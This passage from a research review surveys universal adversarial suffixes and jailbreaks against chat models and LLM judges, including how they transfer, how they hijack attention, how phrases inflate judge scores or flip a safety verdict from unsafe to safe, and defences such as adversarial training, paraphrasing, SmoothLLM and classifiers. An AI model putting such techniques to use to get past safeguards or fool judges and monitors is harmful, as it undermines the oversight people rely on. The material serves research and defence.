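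The suffixes never mention the subject of the question, so they shouldn't change the right answer. The researchers left IMDB out of their totals because added text can change the sentiment of a review, a problem that also affects some of the fluent triggers.

The suffix that transferred best was found using full scientific papers and a question about computer science. It flipped the classification of 90% to 100% of the documents in five other datasets, where the questions were about other subjects, such as whether a news item concerned sports. But the average across all 72 pairs of datasets was 18%, and only 11 pairs reached 50%.

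Transfer across tasks is also less surprising given that all nine tasks asked a yes-or-no question and the attack always turned a correct "yes" into "no". A suffix that favours "no" whatever the question would work on both sports and chemistry. A filter that asks whether a text contains an attack would still be seriously vulnerable to such a suffix. In a test of whether an AI agent's actions were safe, one added note changed the verdict from unsafe to safe in 9 of 30 unseen cases. On a second benchmark, a note made for that benchmark did so in only 1 of 30.

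### Judges that score and judges that compare

Developers also use language models to judge summaries, chatbot answers and exam scripts. A judge can score each text or say which of two texts is better, and *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* found that this choice greatly affects how vulnerable the judge is to attack.

The absolute score in most of its experiments is an average over the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities:

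$$\hat{s} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,P(k)$$

If a judge gives 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5, the score is 4.4. For comparisons, the researchers asked about each pair once in each order, because judges tend to favour one position. If the judge picks text A with probability 0.70 when A comes first and 0.40 when it comes second, A's chance of winning is the average, 0.55.

They searched for phrases on FlanT5-xl, a model with 3 billion parameters, using 40 article summaries and 24 conversation replies. They then added the phrases to texts from other articles and conversations. The table shows the effect of four words on the same model. Scores run from 1 to 5, and the comparison figures are average chances of winning, in per cent.

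| Quality judged | Score, before → after | Comparison, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 50.0 → 51.3 |
| Summaries, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 50.0 → 57.1 |
| Replies, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 50.0 → 53.9 |
| Replies, continuity | 3.02 → 4.32 | 50.0 → 54.1 |

The two columns use different units, so the researchers also compared ranks. With four added words, the scoring judge ranked nearly every attacked text first among the candidates for its article or conversation. The comparing judge moved attacked texts up only slightly. The researchers suggest that comparisons are harder to attack because the phrase has to work against any competing text.

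At least for FlanT5-xl, scoring seems to be less robust than comparison, and not only because the model judges less accurately when it scores. On the overall quality of summaries, its scores did agree less with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.25 against 0.55 for comparisons. But on the continuity of replies, both methods had a correlation of about 0.43, and the scores were still much easier to inflate.

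The researchers tested transfer to the larger models only for scoring, not comparisons. Phrases found on FlanT5-xl also raised scores from Llama 2, Mistral and GPT-3.5, very reliably for the continuity of replies and with mixed success for summaries. Comparisons have been fooled in another way. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites work by Zheng and colleagues in which a "null model" that gave the same output to every question won surprisingly often on automatic benchmarks. That attack is just as universal, but it replaces the whole answer instead of adding a phrase.

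Stronger judges have also failed. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), GPT-4o marked punctuation-only answers correct up to 35% of the time, while judges trained to resist such answers accepted almost none. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 10 judge models against 15 kinds of attack and found no model family that was consistently robust. In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus succeeded 25% to 46% of the time. Those attacks hide instructions in the judged text and may differ from one text to the next, so they are weaker evidence about fixed phrases. GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are all well behind the best models of 2026.

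### Chat models and the claim of universal transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that a gradient search similar to that of Wallace and colleagues could find suffixes that made chat models comply with many harmful requests, and that these suffixes also worked on other models. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested whether such suffixes work across models, using 13 open models.

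They made three new suffixes on each of three groups of models from the 2023 work. For every target, they measured how much a suffix raised the share of answers that another model judged harmful. Counting only the increase matters because some models answered many harmful requests without a suffix.

Transfer was inconsistent. Suffixes from two of the three groups had some effect on MPT-7B-Chat, but OpenChat-3.5 resisted them. The average increase was zero for Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B and one version of Starling-7B. Suffixes did not transfer in either direction even between the 7-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Meade and colleagues reproduced the earlier transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4.

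Transfer was poorest to the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, which had gone through preference optimisation, or training on judgements about which responses are better. OpenChat-3.5 also resisted transfer, although it had not been trained this way. Attacking the preference-optimised models directly was hard too. Suffixes made on the larger Llama 2 raised its own rate of harmful answers by an average of only 4 points. Attacks succeeded within the first few steps of the search on models that had learned to refuse by fine-tuning, which means imitating examples of good responses.

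This difference doesn't show up in ordinary safety tests. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 2 on answers from the finished chat model. The copy gave harmful answers to 0.2% of requests across five benchmarks, compared with none for the chat model, but it was far easier to attack. Learning what a refusal looks like evidently isn't enough to make a model resist attacks. The comparison doesn't show that preference optimisation caused the difference, though, because the chat model had probably also received much more safety training.

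On the fine-tuned models, suffixes made with 25 requests worked at least as well on 25 new ones, and many also worked on different subjects, such as hate speech. A suffix can therefore be universal across requests without being universal across models. The paper's title refers only to the lack of universality across models.

The results also do not prove that the resistant models are safe. Meade and colleagues used one attack method, limited each search to 24 hours and say that transferable suffixes may exist. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that the best of 50 suffixes made on a Llama 2 model worked on 92% of harmful requests. A study that averages results over three suffixes can easily miss one that effective.

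### What predicts whether a suffix transfers

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable differences between suffixes that transfer and those that don't. They made 100 suffixes for each of 100 harmful requests and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests, which gave 990,000 combinations for each of four models.

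Their main tool is the refusal direction. At a chosen layer, they averaged the model's internal activity over harmful requests, did the same for harmless ones and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a vector **v** that points from "harmless" towards "harmful". For a request with activity **a** before the suffix and **a′** after it, the suffix's push away from refusal is

$$\Delta = \mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{v} - \mathbf{a}'\cdot\mathbf{v}$$

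If the reading along **v** falls from 8 to 3, the push is 5. The researchers also measured how far the suffix moves the activity in all other directions, and how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction. They then used a regression to estimate each feature's effect on the chance that a suffix succeeds. A positive number in the table means the feature makes success more likely.

| Feature | Qwen 2.5 | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Llama 3.2 |
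|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request's own refusal reading | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix's push away from refusal | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Suffix's shift in other directions | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |

The numbers are changes in log-odds for an increase of one standard deviation. For Qwen, such an increase in push multiplies the odds of success by e³·⁰⁵, or about 21, when the other features are at their averages. This would raise a suffix's chance of working from 10% to 70%, for example. The push had the largest effect in every model except Vicuna, where the request itself mattered more. Shifts in other directions helped in two models and hurt in the other two. For Llama 3.2, the effect of the request's own reading was too small to distinguish from chance.

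Similarity of meaning between requests explained at most 5% of the variation in success. A suffix made for one request could fail on that request and succeed on unrelated ones. Both results make sense if the suffix acts mainly on the refusal direction, which all harmful requests share, and they fit the geometric explanation of triggers.

Ball and colleagues have much less evidence about transfer between models. Suffixes from Llama 3.2 worked on Qwen more often than the reverse, and the push again predicted success. Too few suffixes from Qwen worked on Llama 3.2 to show a reliable pattern. The regression also doesn't explain why a particular string of tokens produces a strong push.

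### How a suffix crowds out the request

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, traced how these suffixes act inside the model. They made 1,200 suffixes on Gemma2-2B, each for a single harmful request, and tested them on 741 requests. Although the search did not optimize for generality, most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

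Attention carries the suffix's influence to the few formatting tokens that chat software inserts between the user's message and the model's reply. When the researchers blocked that path, the attacks consistently failed. Blocking the paths from the suffix to other parts of the text stopped them only occasionally. The researchers also copied the attention output at the formatting tokens from successful attacks into failed ones with the same request, and most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

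They measured how much each part of the prompt contributes to the last formatting token. If **y** is the total that attention delivers there and **y**<sub>T</sub> is the portion from part *T*, the dominance of *T* is

$$D_T = \frac{\mathbf{y}_T\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2}$$

Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and the rest of the prompt (1, 0). The total is (4, 2), and the dominance scores are 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The scores always add up to 1, though individual scores can be negative.

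Suffixes from the gradient search had over 1.5 times the dominance of other added text, including jailbreak instructions written by people, while the harmful request's contribution almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It could explain why one suffix works on many requests, since the request hardly affects the point where the reply begins. Similarly, a trigger that overrides a CNN's filters outweighs the words of a review.

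More universal suffixes hijacked more strongly, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 350 suffixes at the most informative layer. The relationship held even among attempts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of successful attacks. But the correlation is moderate, so other properties of a suffix must matter too.

### Weakening the strongest attention

The same finding suggests a defence that needs no retraining. For every prompt, the model's operator finds the strongest 1% of the attention contributions from the user's text to the formatting tokens and reduces them to a tenth of their size. The operator doesn't need to know whether the prompt contains a suffix. The table gives percentages before and after this change. AlpacaEval measures the quality of answers to ordinary requests, and MMLU tests knowledge.

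| Model | Attack success rate | AlpacaEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 → 9.3 | 65.6 → 63.4 | 56.7 → 55.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 → 16.3 | 35.2 → 34.2 | 57.5 → 56.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 → 23.7 | 54.3 → 52.7 | 67.3 → 66.7 |

The attacks became 2.5 to 6.4 times less successful, and the models lost at most about two points on either test of usefulness. This is a good trade-off compared with many defences for classifiers. However, the protection was weakest on the largest of the three models, and all three are small by 2026 standards.

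The suffixes in this test also came from searches against the unprotected models, so the defence may look stronger than it is, as A2T training did. An attacker who searched against the protected model might find suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker connections, which the defence leaves unchanged. Such suffixes might be less universal, since suffixes that hijack more strongly tend to be more universal, but confirming this would require a new search.

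## Which defences carry over to large language models

The defence that weakens the strongest attention was designed for language models. The older defences were designed for classifiers about the size of BERT, and not all of them suit models with billions of parameters. Researchers have tried most of these families of defences on larger models, but often against attacks that use a new suffix for each input, so many of the results are only indirect evidence of how well the defences work against universal triggers.

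### Adversarial training at larger sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) turned two families of language model, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers by adding a classification head to each model and fine-tuning the model on 20,000 examples. The models ranged from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters, and the largest had over a hundred times as many as the smaller BERT. The Pythia models learned six tasks: spotting spam, classifying IMDB reviews, judging chatbot replies for helpfulness and for harmlessness, checking whether two passwords match, and comparing the lengths of two words. The Qwen2.5 models learned the first four.

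The main attack, GCG, is the gradient search that Zou and colleagues used on chat models in 2023. Here it searched separately for ten tokens to add to the end of each text. A universal suffix can't do more damage than the best suffix for each text, so the results give a rough upper limit for universal suffixes of the same length. The limit is rough because GCG doesn't always find the best suffix. A high success rate is little evidence about universal triggers, because each suffix may work only on the text it was made for.

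Larger models were not always more robust. On IMDB, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million, and size made no difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on IMDB and harmlessness but not on spam. Size helped most clearly in tests of whether Qwen2.5 chat models would refuse harmful requests. Those models had received safety training, which may explain the difference.

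Howe and colleagues then trained Pythia models of up to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion on attacked texts. In each round, they used the current model's gradients to attack 200 more texts, added these to a pool, and trained on 1,000 texts drawn from both the pool and the original data. They lengthened the search as training went on. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds, and later rounds brought it below 5%. Clean accuracy usually stayed the same or rose. These results are strong because the tests ran new searches against the trained models, some twice as long as any search used in training.

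Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they still used more computation in total because each step of the search and the training requires more of it.

Howe and colleagues measured how much computation an attacker needs for a 2% success rate as the defender uses more computation for adversarial training. Plotted on logarithmic scales, the attacker's requirement rose with a slope below 1 for every model size. With a slope of *s*, doubling the defender's computation multiplies the attacker's requirement by 2*ˢ*. If *s* were 0.5, the requirement would rise by a factor of only about 1.4, so an attacker who also doubled their computation would gain on the defender. The curves moved in the defender's favour as models grew, so defenders could eventually have the advantage, but this extrapolates beyond the largest model tested. The measurements also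 count the computation needed per text, whereas a universal attacker needs only one search for all texts.

The position of the added tokens mattered too. Among models trained on suffixes, the larger ones kept most of their robustness when the tokens were inserted nine-tenths of the way through the text, but no model was reliably robust when the tokens came at the front. This strengthens the doubt about the retraining experiment in *Universal Adversarial Triggers*, which trained and tested only with triggers at the front.

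### Retraining a judge on empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tests universal strings more directly, on judges that compare an answer with a reference solution. The researchers tried ten fixed responses that contain no solution, such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. To train a more resistant judge, they took 20,000 model-written answers, kept only the first sentence of each and labelled it wrong. After checking that none of these sentences matched the ten test responses, they added them to 160,000 ordinary graded answers.

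The table compares three judges based on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The first two columns give the percentage of empty responses that each judge accepted, over five sets of questions. The last column gives Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement with people that is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people |
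|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Trained on ordinary graded answers | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| Also trained on 20,000 first sentences | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

Most of the average improvement came from ordinary training as a judge. The first sentences mainly helped with the worst cases and hardly reduced accuracy. The protection extended to responses not seen in training, but the main tests did not include a search for new responses that would fool the retrained judge.

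Larger models were again no more resistant to attack. Without special training, the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 accepted 67% of the empty responses, five times as many as the 7-billion-parameter version.

An earlier attempt at adversarial training with chat models had failed. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) trained on harmful requests written by people, because generating a single adversarial suffix could take hours, which was too slow to do during training. Optimised suffixes still succeeded at least 95% of the time. The model never saw this kind of attack in training, so the result is a poor guide to adversarial training in general.

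### Separating a model's representations from another's

If triggers work by moving a model's representations in a direction that many models share, a defender could train the model to arrange its representations differently. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) does this without using any attacked texts. It keeps a second model, the "anchor", unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights that makes the protected model represent harmful requests less like the anchor does.

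Their measure of similarity, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how each model groups the same requests. For each model, they make a table **K** of the similarities between its representations of every pair of requests, adjusted so that the averages are zero. Then

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \mathbf{K}_1,\mathbf{K}_2\rangle}{\|\mathbf{K}_1\|\,\|\mathbf{K}_2\|}$$

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds them up. A CKA of 1 means that the models group the requests in the same way, and 0 means that the groupings are unrelated. Training lowers CKA, moves harmful requests towards the model's refusal direction, and keeps its representations and answers on harmless requests close to the originals. It uses 30 harmful requests and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics card.

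The researchers tested five chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. On Mistral-7B, GCG attacks developed on other models succeeded 36% of the time before training and about 1% afterwards. The other four models had little room to improve, because such attacks succeeded on them only 1% to 3% of the time before training.

Wertheizer and colleagues also tested whether suffixes made for one request work on others. They took 15 suffixes, each made for a single request, and added them to 29 other requests. On Mistral-7B, the suffixes worked 51.3% of the time without a defence and 1.8% of the time with AnchorRep. Even without a defence, they worked less than 1% of the time on Llama-3-8B and Vicuna-7B, and 5.3% of the time on Qwen-1.5-14B.

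One explanation for why suffixes transfer between requests is insufficient safety training, but the results for Vicuna count against this explanation. Vicuna was easy to attack when GCG made a new suffix for each request, with a success rate of 86% compared with 76% for Mistral, yet those suffixes hardly ever worked on other requests. Meade and colleagues made their suffixes with a search that averages over many requests, which might find more universal suffixes.

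Separating the two models may matter more for limiting unnecessary refusals than for stopping attacks. When the researchers removed that part of the training on Mistral and kept the rest, transferred attacks still succeeded 0% of the time, but refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 points under the full method.

AnchorRep adds no computation when the model is in use, and scores on a knowledge test fell by at most 1.5 points. The defence is much weaker against direct attacks on the protected model. GCG with a new suffix for each request still succeeded 40% of the time on Mistral and 54% on Vicuna.

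### Normalising a prompt

Nobody seems to have tested a fixed synonym table, such as the Synonym Encoding Method's, on a large language model, and it would probably be a poor fit. Language models read subword tokens, so "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". An ending like "ing" has no synonym, and neither do the fragments and punctuation marks that fill many optimised suffixes. A table could replace whole words before the model splits them, as it does for BERT, but the defender would then have to retrain the model on the encoded text.

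Context-dependent meaning is a bigger obstacle. A sentiment classifier may lose nothing if "substantial" and "large" share a code, because it only has to output a label. A chat model has to answer requests about contracts, program code or the difference between two near-synonyms, where the exact word matters. The model already uses the surrounding words to work out which sense of a word applies, and a fixed table would discard that information before the model could use it.

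Paraphrasing avoids both problems because a second model rewrites the whole prompt. In 2023, Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase harmful requests that ended in a 20-token suffix. The table gives the percentage of requests that each of three models of about 7 billion parameters answered.

| Model | Without suffix | With suffix | With suffix, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 5 | 79 | 5 |
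| Guanaco | 31 | 96 | 33 |
| Alpaca | 95 | 96 | 88 |

Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. Alpaca answered most harmful requests even without the suffix, so its results are less informative. Paraphrasing worked much better here than ATINTER did against most word swaps, probably because a nonsense suffix has no meaning to preserve and the paraphraser usually drops it. The paraphraser is less likely to drop a fluent trigger, which has more meaning to preserve.

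Paraphrasing reduced the quality of answers to ordinary requests by about 10% to 15%. The researchers also showed that the defence can fail when an attacker knows the paraphrasing model's parameters, although they expect attacks to be harder when those are secret. *Jailbreaking Large Language Models Through Alignment Vulnerabilities in Out-of-Distribution Settings* (2024) later found that paraphrasing generally reduced the success of a different attack, but by amounts that varied between models.

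Retokenising is a milder change that leaves the text alone and randomly splits some tokens into smaller pieces, to try to break up the combination that the attacker found. This lowered the suffix's success rate from 79% to 52% on Vicuna and from 95% to 52% on Guanaco, but did not help on Falcon. It also raised the rate at which Vicuna answered harmful requests without a suffix from 6% to 11%, apparently because safety training had taught the model to refuse requests in their usual tokens better than in unusual ones.

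### Voting over altered prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapts randomised voting to chat models. It makes *N* copies of a prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, and gets a response to every copy. It then classifies each response as harmful or not, takes a majority vote, and returns one response that agrees with the majority.

Randomly swapping characters in copies of a prompt works against GCG suffixes because they are fragile. With more than six copies, the attack success rate fell from 98% on Vicuna and about 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. The triggers used on film reviews were much sturdier, since most still worked after random masking had hidden 70% of the words. A word such as "dull" can shift a sentiment score by itself, while a GCG suffix seems to depend on many of its characters being right.

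If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, the vote defeats it with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies, the formula gives 83% for an α of 60% and 99.4% for an α of 80%. Because the copies are altered independently, the formula doesn't overstate the benefit of the vote, as it can for models trained on the same data.

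To calculate α, Robey and colleagues assumed that a suffix always fails once at least *k* of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this rarely holds. On Llama 2, the success rate after *k* random character swaps fell gradually, following roughly

$$0.292\,e^{-0.376k}+0.013$$

This gives an attack success rate of 5.8% after five changes and 4.4% after six, and the rate never reaches zero. The paper therefore assumes only that the attack succeeds with probability at most ε after *k* changes. For *k* = 6 and ε = 5%, it recommends ten copies for a 95% chance of stopping the attack. By its formula, α is about 93% at these settings, so three copies would be enough.

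This guarantee is weaker than the certificates for masked classifiers because Kumarappan and Mehrotra rely on a measured failure rate for one kind of attack on one model. A more robust suffix would need new measurements. They tested only two models, both with 7 billion parameters.

SmoothLLM multiplies the number of model calls by *N*. That is far fewer than the hundreds of runs per text that CR-UTP needs, but each call generates a whole response instead of a label. Even two copies with character swaps greatly reduced the attack's success rate on Vicuna, to 14%. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 77% to 72% on Vicuna and from 77% to 70% on Llama 2. Having the model answer the original prompt whenever the vote finds no attack avoided the performance loss on an instruction-following test.

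*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) replaces the random characters with rewrites that preserve the prompt's meaning, because typing errors make answers to ordinary prompts worse. In effect, it combines paraphrasing with a vote.

Voting is much less useful when all the responses are to the same unaltered text. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* tested judges that reasoned step by step and voted over five attempts. The share of empty responses accepted fell from 67% to 51% for the largest Qwen2.5 judge but rose from 13% to 40% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The experiment changed the reasoning and the voting together, so the vote may not have caused the increase. Still, all five attempts used the same misleading text, so they were likely to share the same mistake.

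### Perplexity filters

Jain and colleagues also tried rejecting prompts with high perplexity. Their filter caught every suffix on four of five models and 99% on the fifth. A second version measured perplexity in windows of ten tokens, so a short trigger stands out even in a long text. The three trigger words that raised a 200-word article's average loss only from 4 to 4.1 would raise the average to 6.4 in a window containing all three.

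The filters wrongly flagged 6% and 9% of ordinary prompts, too many for flagged prompts to be rejected outright. Jain and colleagues suggest sending them to another defence instead. The attack became much less effective when its search also had to keep perplexity low. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, as of late 2023, gradient-based attacks had difficulty with both perplexity filters and paraphrasing. It also warns that the field still lacked good adaptive attacks to test these defences.

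Attacks that produce more natural text have weakened the case for perplexity filters. BEAST, one of the attacks that Howe and colleagues used, builds suffixes from words that are likely under a language model. In a sample of 21 texts, these suffixes raised the text's highest ten-token perplexity in only two. Ordinary texts varied so much in perplexity that any threshold would have missed many attacks or caused many false alarms. Adversarial training on GCG lowered BEAST's success rate, so such training can help where a filter fails.

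Other experiments had similar results. In *LinkPrompt*, a filter that removes out-of-place words was generally less effective against the paper's more natural triggers than against older ones. In *MemPoison* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI agents' stored memories, a strict perplexity limit stopped some older attacks but could not stop the new one without making the agent noticeably less useful.

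### Classifiers that guard a chat model

A detector trained on examples can look for harmful content instead of odd wording. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, which Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the response as the model writes it.

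The training data come from a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes examples of both, and other programs translate them, rephrase them and turn some into simulated attacks. Le and colleagues similarly trained a detector on the defender's own triggers, but the attacks here are far more varied. The response can also be checked, because a harmful response is recognisable whatever trigger produced it. Ordinary text classification has no equivalent check, since a wrong sentiment label looks like any other label.

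Sharma and colleagues use "universal jailbreak" for a strategy that reliably gets past a model's safeguards on the vast majority of questions in a subject. The term covers more than fixed strings, since the user may reword the prompt for each question. In over 3,000 hours of attempts on an early version of their defence, no participant got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model, but that version refused too many harmless requests. A later version blocked over 95% of simulated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and needed 23.7% more computation.

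*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version, whose classifiers evaluate each response together with its prompt. A first stage that uses very little compute screens every conversation and passes only suspicious ones to a second stage. This first stage is a linear classifier that takes Claude's internal activity as input, much as Raina and Gales detected triggers from BERT's representations.

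In a trial on real traffic, the new system flagged 0.05% of conversations. This is below the 0.1% false-alarm rate at which half of a detector's alarms would be real if one text in 1,000 were an attack. The new system used a fortieth of the computation of an intermediate design, which used about 50% more than the older system. If the older system's overhead was 23.7%, the new system's is roughly 1%.

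Participants spent over 1,700 hours attacking the new system, and none found a strategy that got it to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unguarded model. The evidence that judging prompt and response together improves robustness is less certain. Participants found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on the older design and 2 in 226,000 on the first new design. The older design's rate would predict about 4, so the difference could be luck. The second new design had 5 in 569,000, against about 11 predicted, so luck is a less likely explanation. However, experts outside the test programme found universal jailbreaks for that second design, with substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues accept that no defence is perfectly robust.

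### How directly the tests bear on universal triggers

The table sets the families side by side. Its last column shows whether the test used one fixed string on many inputs.

| Defence | Largest model protected in the tests | Result | Fixed string? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Howe and colleagues) | 11.6 billion parameters | GCG success below 5% | No |
| Retraining a judge (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*) | 32 billion | At most 5.4% of empty responses accepted | Yes |
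| Separating representations (Wertheizer and colleagues) | 14 billion | 51.3% → 1.8% on Mistral-7B | Yes |
| Synonym table | No known test | – | – |
| Paraphrasing (Jain and colleagues) | 7 billion | 79% → 5% on Vicuna | Unclear |
| Voting over altered characters (Robey and colleagues) | GPT-4, size not public | GCG success below 1% on two smaller models | Apparently not |
| Voting over masked copies (CR-UTP) | GPT-3.5, size not public | Over 30 points lower on SST with Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 | Yes |
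| Constitutional Classifiers (Cunningham and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4, size not public | No universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours | No, reusable strategies |

The three tests marked "yes" and the test of weakened attention used strings that the researchers had not optimised against the protected model. New attacks may succeed where stored ones fail, as with TextFooler on Yelp. Howe and colleagues did search again after training, but separately for each text. Their results are still the best available guide, at least for suffixes, to how a language model would withstand a new universal search.
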